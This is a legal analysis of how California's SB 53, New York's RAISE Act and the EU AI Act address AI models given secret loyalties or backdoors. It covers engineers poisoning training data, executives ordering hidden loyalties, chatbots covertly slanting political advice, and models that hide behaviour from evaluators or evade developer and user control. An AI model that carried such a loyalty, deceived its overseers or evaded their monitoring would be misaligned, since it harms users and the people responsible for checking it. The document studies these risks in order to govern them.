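New York, unlike California, also requires a disclosure statement. According to the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer must file one before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years or whenever the information changes materially. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list need only include owners of 50% or more.

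This list could help someone looking for a secret loyalty, because a major owner is an obvious person to test for. But it would often omit the chief executive, who may own less than 5% of a private company or a large minority stake in a public one. The office must publish the names of companies that have filed, but the act does not clearly require it to name their owners.

A more useful question would be whether the developer has trained or instructed a model to favour a particular person or company. The office might be able to make developers answer it in the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". A developer might object that a form for names and addresses shouldn't ask about training. If that objection failed, a false answer would be false information in a disclosure statement. The act penalises this separately from other false statements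 and allows no good-faith defence.

### What the EU documents reveal

Annex XI of the AI Act requires more relevant disclosures about hidden loyalties than the American laws do. The provider must document what the model is designed to optimise for, along with its main design choices and the reasons for them. If a team has trained a model to serve the company's chief executive, accurate documentation has to say so. The exemption for open-source models does not cover systemic-risk models.

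The AI Office sees this documentation only on request. In Zacherl's copy of the Code, each request must state its purpose and cover only what the office strictly needs for its task. Signatories must update the documentation and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release, so an investigator could later compare what the company wrote with what it had done. They must also protect the documented information from unintended alterations, which is a more explicit protection than the Code gives the model's system prompt.

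Companies that build their own AI systems on a model are entitled to the parts of the documentation meant for them. They can also ask for anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and a signatory must normally answer within 14 days. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code is surely a limitation. But the customer in the lone-engineer case may not have this right, because it uses the model to write software rather than building it into its own AI system. Even a customer with this right would have little reason to ask about a backdoor it did not suspect.

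The Model Report required by the Code is the most useful of these documents for detecting tampering, because it gives the AI Office a statement of intended behaviour to compare with what the model does. In the prompt-edit case, the prompt in the report would have differed from the live one for about a day. In the lone-engineer case, the report would describe the company's intentions correctly, but the model would not follow them. In the executive case, the stated principles would be false from the start, if the chief executive's intentions count as the company's. The public sees only a summary of the report, and only where the Code requires one.

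*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, such as an instruction in a published specification of the model's behaviour. It suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might address open loyalties, but that secret ones are designed to escape all three and so need technical solutions. Disclosure rules are still of some use against secret loyalties because they can force a company to make a false statement to hide one, even if they do not reveal the loyalty itself.

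### False statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The rule applies wherever a statement is made, so a claim in an interview or blog post can break it, as can one in a transparency report.

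The limits on subject matter exclude much of what a company might say about a model with a hidden loyalty. If a company claims that its chatbot has no political bias, and the chatbot secretly favours a senator, the claim is false but has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The same is usually true of "our model puts users first". The rule does cover a claim that the model could not carry out a cyberattack on its own initiative, because a cyberattack could be catastrophic. It also covers a claim that the company checked its training data as its framework requires, even if the tampering turns out to be harmless, because that is a statement about compliance. A framework that promises more about insiders therefore gives the company more ways to break the rule by exaggerating its precautions.

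Neither SB 53 nor the current RAISE Act mentions omissions, such as a company's failure to disclose a loyalty. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act. The current version also drops the word "knowingly" and covers statements outside the required documents. Leaving out information can still make a statement misleading. A large developer that summarised its reassuring safety tests but left out the one that revealed a dangerous loyalty would have made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A developer that had never tested for loyalties, and never claimed to have done so, probably would not have made one.

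### When the company does not know

In the lone-engineer case, only the engineer knows about the backdoor when the company publishes its transparency report. Much of the report will still be true, including any statement that the company's tests found no catastrophic risk. But a statement that the model poses no such risk might be false, depending on the customer and on whether the backdoor fits the definition of catastrophic risk.

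Both states excuse a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The company believed what it wrote, so it acted in good faith, at least if the court does not treat the engineer's knowledge as the company's. A leader's knowledge would be much harder to separate from the company's. Whether the statement was reasonable depends on what the company had done to find out. A company that had checked its training data and found no tampering could reasonably say so, but it would be unreasonable to announce that nobody had tampered with the data without having looked.

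The case is harder if the engineer supplied the information herself. Suppose the staff who write the report ask the post-training team whether anyone made unreviewed changes to the data, and she falsely answers no. The writers then publish her lie without knowing it. The company's best argument is that it reasonably trusted the team responsible for the data. That argument is weaker if the company's framework had named insiders as a threat, because the company then relied on the word of a possible culprit.

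Once the colleague tells his manager about the backdoor, the company can no longer in good faith repeat its earlier assurances about the model. Neither act expressly requires the company to correct the old report. The acts prohibit developers from *making* a false statement, and the company made this one while it was still excusable. The Attorney General could argue that a company keeps making a statement for as long as the statement stays on its website, and a court might agree because customers still rely on the page. A cautious company would correct the page or take it down.

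The EU rule on incorrect information covers more subjects than the American laws, but it applies only to answers to formal requests. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a general-purpose model's provider for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in such an answer. The rule is not limited to catastrophic risk, so an answer about political bias could break it. The word "incomplete" also covers an omission that the American laws might excuse. A signatory sends its Model Report without waiting for a request, so the rule would not cover a false report. But a false report would still break the signatory's commitments, and the signatory could not honestly use it as evidence that it complied with Article 55.

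A company that did not know about the tampering would be treated much the same in the EU, California and New York. If it had been careful, it would have a defence in California and New York and would not have been negligent in the EU. But a company that assured the AI Office, without checking, that no engineer could change its training data unnoticed could be liable under the EU rule even if it believed what it said.

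### Does the ban on manipulative AI cover secret loyalties?

A false description is an offence against disclosure rules. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act goes further and prohibits certain manipulative systems altogether. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the prohibition into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
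- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so causing them to decide differently;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a data protection think tank, treats this as a fifth condition and calls the threshold high. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on the article's meaning.

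Suppose a company secretly trains a chatbot to favour a candidate for president of an EU country. The chatbot gives voters his best arguments and his opponent's worst, and leaves out his scandals unless someone asks about them by name, but it does not invent facts. It tells anyone who asks that it has no preference.

The assurance could count as a deceptive technique because it is false. The European Commission's guidelines describe such techniques as presenting false or misleading information, with the aim or effect of deceiving people, in a way that undermines their free choice. The selective answers could count too. The Commission takes guidance from EU consumer law, and the Court of Justice has held under that law that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The Commission also gives "misdirection" as an example of a subliminal technique,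 in which a system draws attention to some content so that people do not notice other content.

Because the loyalty is concealed, the condition about techniques is fairly easy to satisfy. The company could answer that every salesman and newspaper columnist selects facts. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the guidelines do not regard personalised advertising as inherently manipulative, and lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. But Future of Privacy Forum explains that persuasion is lawful when it works transparently and respects people's autonomy. Unlike readers of a campaign leaflet, who know who paid for it, the chatbot's users think they are getting neutral advice.

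Distortion is harder to show but still plausible. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an informed decision requires knowledge of the relevant facts, including how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. A voter who does not know about the loyalty lacks that knowledge. Authorities must show that the technique was likely to impair the judgement of an average member of the group it reached, but need not prove that any particular person changed their vote. The impairment must be substantial, however, and a chatbot that moved one undecided voter in fifty could decide a close election while having almost no effect on the average voter. The guidelines allow an authority to consider individuals when the manipulation is personalised, but this would help only if the chatbot tailored its slant to each voter.

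### The problem of significant harm

The case against the political chatbot is weakest on harm. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types. They mention broader harm to society, but mostly as something that may accompany the others. Voting for a candidate they would otherwise have rejected does not obviously injure voters or make them poorer. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly thinks that political targeting based on profiling could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm.

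But the European Commission's guidelines ask authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects as well as immediate ones, and treat harm as more likely to be significant if it affects many people or is difficult to reverse. An election result affects everyone in a country and can be hard to reverse. The guidelines also list elections, along with health and education, among the sensitive contexts where false output from a generative model is likely to have serious consequences. Protecting democracy is one of the Act's stated purposes.

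These arguments would probably not be enough. Under the guidelines, the effects on individuals must always be material and significant, and authorities should read the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines. To call a slanted chatbot illegal, a regulator would also have to decide what an unslanted one would have told voters, which would be uncomfortable for a government. The argument would be much stronger if the chatbot told the opponent's supporters the wrong polling date or encouraged violence against them.

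A loyalty to a company could meet the test more easily, because financial losses are easier to measure than political influence. A chatbot that steers savers into its principal's risky investment fund, and hides the connection, might cost some of them their retirement savings. That looks like deception, a distorted decision and significant financial harm. A chatbot that recommends its principal's slightly worse headphones would not meet the test, even if it did so ten million times, because no buyer loses much. The scale might attract an authority's interest, but the test would still require material harm to individuals.

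The lone-engineer case may fit Article 5 better than the political chatbot does, although backdoors in code are very different from the flashing images and fake relatives in the guidelines. The model presents flawed code as sound, and the customer's programmer installs it, which he would not have done if he had known about the flaw. This exposes the customer to a serious financial loss. A defence lawyer would say that the article protects personal autonomy, and that a software bug does not subvert anyone's free will. That seems a fair reading of the article's purpose, though its wording is broader.

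Another example in the guidelines comes close to a secret loyalty: a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission considers this deceptive, and possibly prohibited if significant harm is reasonably likely. The system deceives the evaluators, but the harm may fall on other people. The article covers harm to "another person" as well as to the person whose decision the system distorts. So if a model hid its loyalty from testers, the distorted decision could be the developer's decision to release it. Regulators would then not have to show how the model had influenced each user, but they would still have to show significant harm.

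Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, so it was already in force when xAI's staff edited Grok's prompt, although member states had until August to designate the authorities that enforce it. Grok's posts about South Africa in May were too conspicuous to be effective manipulation. The February edit, which shielded Musk and Trump from criticism, was closer to the kind of hidden influence the article is about, but it would be hard to identify anyone who suffered significant harm from it.

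### Who has to comply with Article 5?

Article 5 applies to AI systems, and its duties fall on their providers and deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A model is a component of a system, and a chatbot is a system built on a model. A developer that offers its own chatbot in the EU provides both the model and the system, so Article 5 binds it. If the developer sells only access to the model and another firm builds a chatbot on it, that firm is the system's provider, and the developer has a good argument that Article 5 does not bind it.

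As with Article 15(5), the duty would then fall on a firm that cannot inspect how the model was trained. The European Commission softens this by interpreting each company's responsibilities in proportion to its role and control, and by asking who is best placed to prevent the harm. That protects an innocent firm, but it does not make the model's developer the provider of a system. The Commission could pursue the developer for poor security or a false description of its model. If the developer supplies a general-purpose *system*, such as a ready-made chatbot that other firms put on their websites, the Commission expects it, under the guidelines, to build in safeguards before release.

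A provider can break Article 5 without meaning to. The article covers techniques that merely have the "effect" of distorting behaviour, and the guidelines include systems that have learned to manipulate people without any human intending it. A company whose engineer secretly trained a loyalty into its chatbot could not defend itself simply by saying it had not known. But the authorities would consider whether it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and had taken appropriate steps to prevent it. A company that has signed the Code has promised to plan for insider threats, so it would struggle to call tampering by its own staff unforeseeable and would have to rely on the quality of its precautions.

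The ban does not cover training, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. An engineer or executive can therefore build a secret loyalty into a model without anyone yet breaching Article 5. The exclusion ends when the company releases the system or puts it into service for its own staff in the EU. Internal use remains exempt if the company developed the system solely for scientific research, but a company that also sells the system could hardly claim that.

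## Can the person who tampered be penalised?

California and New York cannot use their frontier AI laws to fine an engineer for planting a backdoor, and the EU almost certainly cannot use the AI Act to do so. The main penalties in all three laws apply to the company, which may have to pay even if its employee deceived it, depending on what it had promised and how careful it had been.

| Breach | Maximum penalty | Who pays | Who enforces |
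|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: missing or defective documents, false statements, unreported incidents, failure to follow the framework | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers | California Attorney General, in a civil action |
| RAISE Act: the same breaches | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers | New York Attorney General, in a civil action |
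| RAISE Act: missing or false disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Whoever had to file the statement | New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| AI Act, Article 101: breach of the duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Providers of general-purpose models | European Commission |
| AI Act, Article 99: practices that Article 5 prohibits | €35 million or, for a business, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher | Operators of AI systems | Mainly national authorities |
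| AI Act, Article 99: duties on high-risk systems and some transparency duties | €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher | Operators of AI systems | Mainly national authorities |

### What the company risks

A million dollars is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 can penalise, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The act ties the amount to the severity of the violation but does not specify how to count violations. Suppose a company promises in its framework to check for tampering before every training run, then skips ten checks. The Attorney General could claim ten violations, while the company would argue that there was only one.

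SB 53's penalties also do not cover every developer that has duties under the act. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section, in AGORA's copy, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that lied about tampering would break the act without risking its civil penalty, although the Attorney General might still sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

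New York's official text, the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), triples the maximum penalty after a first violation. It also rules out private lawsuits under the RAISE Act, and only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so the customer in the lone-engineer case could not claim compensation under either law. On 17 November 2026, New York's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, including the RAISE Act, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The unit was still hiring lawyers at the time.

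After notice and a hearing, the office that receives disclosure statements can impose a separate penalty without going to court. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. At $1,000 a day, a company that left false information in its statement for a year would owe $365,000.

The European fines can be much larger. Under Article 101, a provider with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can impose the fine if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, gives false or incomplete answers to a formal request, ignores measures the Commission has asked for, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider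 made under a code of practice.

### Could an employee be a "frontier developer"?

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". It does not define "person", but the word must include individuals as well as companies, since the act uses "natural person" when it means only humans. An engineer on the post-training team has helped to train a model, and the engineer who typed the command to start the run has arguably initiated its training. Read on its own, the definition might include either of them.

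The rest of the act rules out that reading. To be a frontier developer, a person must also have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, and in ordinary language the company used that computing power. If engineers counted as frontier developers, each would have to publish a transparency report with the address of their own website. The act's whistleblower chapter also forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against its employees, so it treats the developer and the employee as different people.

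Even if a court accepted the literal reading, it could not fine the engineer, because the penalty applies only to a *large* frontier developer. She would need revenue above $500 million, counted together with that of her affiliates. An affiliate is a person who controls another, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. In company law, control normally means the power to direct a business through ownership or votes, not an employer's authority over its staff. The developer's revenue might therefore be counted with that of someone who owns a controlling stake in it, but not with that of an ordinary member of staff.

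The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act removes the doubt about the word "person" by defining it to include an individual and a "group of persons acting in concert". Two engineers who conspired to poison a dataset would be a "person" under the act, but they would still have to meet the computing and revenue tests, so the wider definition makes no difference to them. In practice, the definition stops a developer from escaping the law by operating as a partnership or a loose association.

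The daily penalty for disclosure statements comes closer to reaching an individual. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) applies it to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines, without a current statement, or who submits false information in "its disclosure". But the penalty clause refers to each day "the entity" fails to file or correct the statement, which suggests that the drafters had a company in mind. If an employee gave the company a false list of owners, the resulting false disclosure would still be the company's.

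Governor Hochul described the final act as "holding the biggest developers accountable for their safety and transparency protocols", according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act's wording does little more than that.

### Could an employee be a "provider" or another "operator"?

An individual can be a provider under the AI Act, because the definition covers any "natural or legal person". A programmer who builds a general-purpose model alone and sells it under her own name would qualify. The engineer in the lone-engineer case would not, because her employer places the model on the market under its own name.

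The EU rule on modifying general-purpose models seems at first to fit her better. Someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified version, with duties limited to the modification. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Commission presumes someone has become a provider if the modification uses at least a third of the computing power that went into the original model. This threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the change could substantially alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

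A backdoor would almost never reach the computing threshold. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the one-third threshold is more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and training on a few hundred poisoned documents uses a minute fraction of that. Endal and colleagues criticise the threshold because a modification can change a model's behaviour and risks considerably without much computing. If regulators relied on the underlying test instead, they might well find that a backdoor had substantially changed the model's systemic risk. Rewriting a system prompt is less likely to count. Endal and colleagues describe a company that built chatbots on GPT-4 and changed only the prompts and the documents the model could consult. The company concluded that it had not become a model provider.

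The size of the change matters less than the reason for the rule, which is that models pass from one company to another. When a bank's software supplier retrains a model it got from OpenAI and sells the result, OpenAI may not know what the supplier did, so the law makes the supplier responsible for its own changes. When an engineer inside OpenAI alters a model, her employer still controls and sells it, and remains responsible for it as the provider. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models treat further development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life. If the engineer copied the model and released her altered version under her own name, the rule could apply to her, but she would then have stolen the model as well as tampered with it.

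The Act's wider category of "operator" includes providers, deployers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and some product manufacturers. Only "deployer" could plausibly describe a rogue employee. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. An employee who uses the company's chatbot as instructed acts under the company's authority, but one who secretly rewrites its prompt to push her own message does not. European data protection law has a precedent for treating such a person separately from the employer. In 2019 the data protection authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg fined a police officer €1,400 for looking up a private contact in official databases, because he had acted for his own purposes.

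By analogy, a national authority could call the employee in the prompt-edit case a deployer. Article 99 allows for offenders that are not businesses, since the percentage of turnover applies only "if the offender is an undertaking". But a deployer has to use a system, and altering the instructions of a chatbot that other people use may not count as use. The definition also excludes personal, non-professional activity, so she could argue that a private political campaign falls within that exclusion. An authority would reply that she had acted at work, on a commercial product, and that the effects were public. Even if the authority won that argument, it would have to find a duty that she had broken, most likely the ban on manipulative AI, which requires significant harm.

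### What can member states add?

National governments can do little to change this for general-purpose models, because only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on them. Under Article 99, member states must set penalties for other infringements by operators. A country could allow fines on individuals who are operators, but the Act does not require it to fine an operator's employees or managers. No implementing law appears to fine an employee specifically for tampering with a model.

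Italy's AI law of September 2025 added criminal provisions that go beyond the Act. It criminalised spreading harmful deepfakes of someone without their consent, an offence an individual can commit. It also instructed the government to create offences for failing to adopt security measures when producing or professionally using AI systems, where the failure endangers life, public safety or national security. Such an offence could reach a manager who neglected security. It would suit the engineer less well, because she deliberately abused her position rather than neglecting a safeguard.

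Older national law may matter more for managers. Germany's general statute on regulatory offences allows fines on owners and managers whose failure to supervise staff made a breach possible. German implementing rules and EU law would determine whether an authority could use it alongside the AI Act's penalties. The statute would not apply to the security duty in Article 55, which the Commission enforces.

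### Fining a company that is the victim

In the lone-engineer case, the frontier laws can penalise only the company, even though the engineer deceived it. SB 53 does not require proof that a company broke its framework intentionally or carelessly. If the framework promised a result, such as no unapproved changes to training data, the Attorney General could therefore seek a penalty from the company. The company's innocence would matter only in assessing how severe the violation was.

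The good-faith defence for false statements does not cover breaches of a framework. This makes some sense, because the company writes its own framework and can decide how much to promise. New York has the same rules.

Fault matters much more in the EU, because Article 101 allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The engineer acted intentionally, and if her intention counted as the company's, the Commission could treat the company as a deliberate offender even though she acted against its interests.

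In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case about a German property company, the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. The authority need not show that managers took part or knew, because a company is liable for anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf. Under that test, the engineer's intention probably cannot be attributed to her employer. Editing training data was part of her job, but she did not plant a flaw in a customer's software on the company's behalf.

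The Commission could still fine the company for its own negligence. A company that let one person change training data, kept no record of the change and never looked for signs of poisoning would struggle to show that it had been careful. If the company had followed good practice and an exceptionally skilled employee still got past its safeguards, it would have a strong defence. The court reached its conclusion partly because data protection law lists the "intentional or negligent character" of a breach among the factors that determine a fine. Article 99 of the AI Act contains the same phrase, so authorities will probably have to prove at least negligence under that article too.

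A company that paid a fine could try to recover its losses by suing the engineer, as ByteDance did with its former intern. But few engineers could repay a fine calculated from a large company's turnover.

### Two laws that name individuals

The drafters could have written personal duties into these laws. The EU's NIS2 Directive and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act both deal with failures inside companies and hold particular people responsible.

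NIS2, adopted in December 2022, sets cybersecurity rules for organisations such as energy suppliers, hospitals and cloud computing companies. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve security measures, oversee their implementation and take training. Member states must ensure that members of these bodies can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on security measures, which must cover access control and the security risks that staff pose. If one of the most important organisations fails to correct its problems by a deadline, authorities can also seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managing it.

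The EU already had this example to follow when it adopted the AI Act eighteen months later. But Article 55 places the duty to protect a model on the provider alone and does not mention the provider's managers. Some AI developers may fall within NIS2 anyway, for instance because they also sell cloud computing. Their managers could then have personal duties for the security of the company's systems, though the directive was not written with altered models in mind. An engineer who is not a manager has no such duties under either law.

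Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify, for each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

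A similar certificate would not catch the engineer in the lone-engineer case, and a chief executive unaware of the backdoor could sign it honestly. Its effect would be indirect, because officers who must sign something under threat of prison tend to ask the people below them for written assurances, and someone would have to ask the post-training team whether its data was clean. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no signature. A New York bill called RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings and would impose daily fines, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

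Sarbanes-Oxley also contains an offence that anyone can commit, from a junior clerk to a chief executive. It punishes "whoever" knowingly falsifies or destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation. SB 53 instead begins its duties with "a frontier developer shall", so an employee cannot break them, whatever she does to the model.

### What other laws can do

SB 53 leaves the engineer subject to other laws. Its duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law", and it does not limit existing rights or remedies. The RAISE Act contains almost the same clause. These clauses do not create an offence, but they prevent a defendant from arguing that the frontier statute has replaced the general law.

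State attorneys general have already used general law in cases about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. The Legal 500 notes that they have usually relied on consumer protection statutes. California's suit against OpenAI targets the company's conduct, and Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI", the Los Angeles Times reported. Targeting the company makes sense where no employee ordered the attack. If an employee deliberately corrupted a model, any personal liability would have to come from computer-crime, fraud or employment law.

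## What changes if the company's leaders order the tampering?

An engineer who poisons a dataset acts against her employer's wishes. In the executive case, the chief executive, who normally tells the staff what the company wants, orders a secret loyalty. Several provisions in the American laws depend on who consented to a change or knew about it, so his involvement helps the company under some and hurts it under others.

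### Can a chief executive authorise the change?

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification" by internal or external parties. A chief executive is an internal party, but the act does not define "unauthorized" or specify whose permission counts. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same phrase and also leaves it undefined.

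The company's lawyer can argue that the company authorised the modification, because boards leave the running of the business, including decisions about how to train models, to the chief executive. He approved this training, and the team obeyed him.

But an officer's authority comes from the company, and he may generally use it only for the company's purposes. A chief executive who can approve a ten-million-dollar payment to a supplier cannot secretly approve one to himself. By the same reasoning, his power to direct training does not let him give the company's model a hidden loyalty to him. He also hid the project from the board, which suggests he knew the directors would have refused.

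That reasoning is weaker if he can point to some benefit for the company. He might claim that its sales depend on his reputation, so a model that quietly defends him protects the business. Courts are usually reluctant to second-guess commercial decisions. If the directors knew and agreed, or if he owns the whole company, it is hard to identify anyone whose permission was missing. The clause therefore does little to protect the public when a company's leaders all agree, although it may protect the company from its chief executive.

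The Attorney General has a better argument under the developer's own framework. Suppose the framework promises that a second person will review every change to unreleased weights and that the company will log each one, but the chief executive tells his team to skip both steps. The company must follow its framework. He can relax the rule by publishing a revised framework, but privately exempting himself would put the company in breach. The company also could not easily blame a rogue employee, as it might in the lone-engineer case, because the instruction came from the person in charge.

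The argument fails if the framework gives the chief executive the final say. An exception for "changes approved by leadership" could look like routine drafting, but it could also make the chief executive's order to tamper comply with the framework. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders may also influence internal reviews. They add that nobody has tested whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, covers employees who corrupt a model through access they legitimately hold. Prosecutors might therefore face the same argument about authorisation in a criminal court.

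### Can a model deceive a company whose leader is in on it?

The category of critical safety incident most likely to cover a secret loyalty requires the model to use deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. If the chief executive ordered the deception, the company could argue that the model had not deceived the developer, because the chief executive's knowledge counts as the company's.

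The developer is the company, though, and the chief executive is only one of the people acting for it. A safety team checks a model's behaviour on the company's behalf, so a model that feeds the team false records has undermined the company's monitoring, even if the chief executive approves. This reading also fits the purpose of incident reporting, since a model that can defeat its overseers is equally dangerous whoever trained it to.

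Even on that reading, the company may not have to report anything for a long time, because the reporting deadlines in both states depend on what the developer has discovered or learned. If the chief executive's knowledge counts as the company's, the company knew from the start, but it can argue that the model never deceived it. If his knowledge does not count, the model did deceive the company, but the company has not discovered this yet. Either way, it can claim that no report is due until someone outside his circle finds out.

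The Attorney General could answer that the two provisions serve different purposes, so the chief executive's knowledge might count under one but not the other. A court could hold that the model deceived the developer because it got past the safety team, and that the developer had discovered the incident because its most senior officer knew. That would be a sensible result, but neither act contains a rule about whose knowledge counts as the company's, so the judge would have to rely on general law.

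### A model turned against its users

The leaders' consent matters less under the definition of catastrophic risk. One way a model can meet that definition is by evading "the control of its frontier developer or user". The deception category mentions only the developer, so the words "or user" must add something here. The natural reading is that they cover a model that obeys its developer but escapes its users' control. If the developer's chief executive wants the model to have a secret loyalty, that doesn't mean its customers have agreed to it.

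Suppose an electricity company uses the model to manage part of its network and instructs it to take orders only from the control room. If the model secretly acts for the developer's chief executive instead, it has clearly evaded its user's control. A chatbot that slants its advice about which phone to buy is a weaker example, because the customer can still ignore the advice.

A secretly loyal model appears to follow the user's instructions while it serves someone else's aims. This differs from ordinary refusals, which the company might cite to argue that users never fully control a commercial model. Developers do decide which requests a model will refuse, but a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent does so openly and isn't evading anyone. The user can see what has happened and go elsewhere.

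The word "user" covers customers but also company staff, such as a researcher who asks the model to help train its successor. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the earliest route to catastrophic harm. Once a model can train the next one by itself, it could pass its loyalty on to each new generation without further help from the attacker. The researcher would believe she was directing the work while the model did something she had not asked for.

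Another part of the definition covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The chief executive's involvement could help the company here, because if he personally directed the model to break into a rival's computers, the company's lawyers could argue that a human had supervised the attack. A court might answer that supervision by the culprit is not "meaningful", but the word could equally refer to how closely he controlled the model. The lawyers' argument fails if the model chooses its own targets and methods, because then even he is not supervising it.

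The phrase about users is part of a definition. It brings the most dangerous secret loyalties under the duties that depend on catastrophic risk, including the rule against false statements, but it doesn't make a secret loyalty illegal in itself. The risk must still meet the high threshold for casualties or property damage.

### When the leader's knowledge counts against the company

Under that rule, tampering ordered by an executive is easier to punish than tampering by a lone engineer. The good-faith defence may well protect a company that an engineer has fooled. But a chief executive who has had the model trained to escape its users' control isn't acting in good faith if he approves a report that says they can always control it. If his knowledge counts as the company's, the company loses the defence too.

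The case would be harder if honest employees wrote the report and the chief executive never read it. The company could argue that the people who made the statement believed it. But American courts commonly attribute to a company what its officers know about matters within their responsibilities, and a chief executive is responsible for what the company tells the public about its main product. He also caused the error by hiding the truth from the employees who wrote the report.

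The company's best reply would be the common exception for someone who acts against the company's interests. Some courts apply it only where the company gained nothing from the wrongdoing, but this company sold the model and kept the money. The exception is also unconvincing if the chief executive controls the company so completely that nobody else could have stopped him. It is more persuasive if independent directors uncovered the loyalty, dismissed him and told the authorities, because the penalty would then fall on a company whose remaining leaders had done the right thing, while the frontier laws would impose nothing on him.

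The company could use the clause about other responsible persons in the New York State Senate's text to blame its former chief executive. As in the lone-engineer case, this would be a defense against a claim about harm, but not against a charge of lying.

In the EU, the test in *Deutsche Wohnen* makes a company liable for people who act on its behalf. A lone engineer probably fails that test. A chief executive who directs the training of the company's main product seems much more likely to meet it, although his lawyers could still argue that he was acting for himself. If the Commission won that argument, it could treat the company's breach as intentional and would not have to examine how careful the other staff had been.

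In California and New York, attributing the tampering to the company does not expand the topics covered by the rule on false statements. If the loyalty only makes the model praise the chief executive, a knowingly false public denial would probably not break that rule.

### Senior management in the EU Code

The Code addresses leaders more directly. Zacherl's copy lists senior management first among its examples of who might carry out the "hostile operations" that count as insider threats. The definition applies whether or not the operation was authorised, and a signatory cannot limit its Security Goal to threats from junior staff.

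The definition clearly covers a head of research who corrupts a model behind the chief executive's back, but it covers the chief executive less clearly. The examples go on to list a senior researcher and then "other disgruntled employees", which suggests that the drafters had in mind managers with a grudge against the company. A chief executive who is using the company for his own ends may have no such grudge. The answer also depends on whom an operation must be hostile to. If it must be hostile to the company, the argument about consent applies again. If it can be hostile to the public, a secret loyalty easily qualifies, and that reading suits the Code's aim of reducing systemic risk.

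Authorisation also matters under Commitment 6, because its opening sentence refers to unauthorised access. A chief executive's access is usually authorised, so the commitment might not cover it. The AI Office could argue that naming senior managers would achieve little if they could avoid the commitment by approving their own access.

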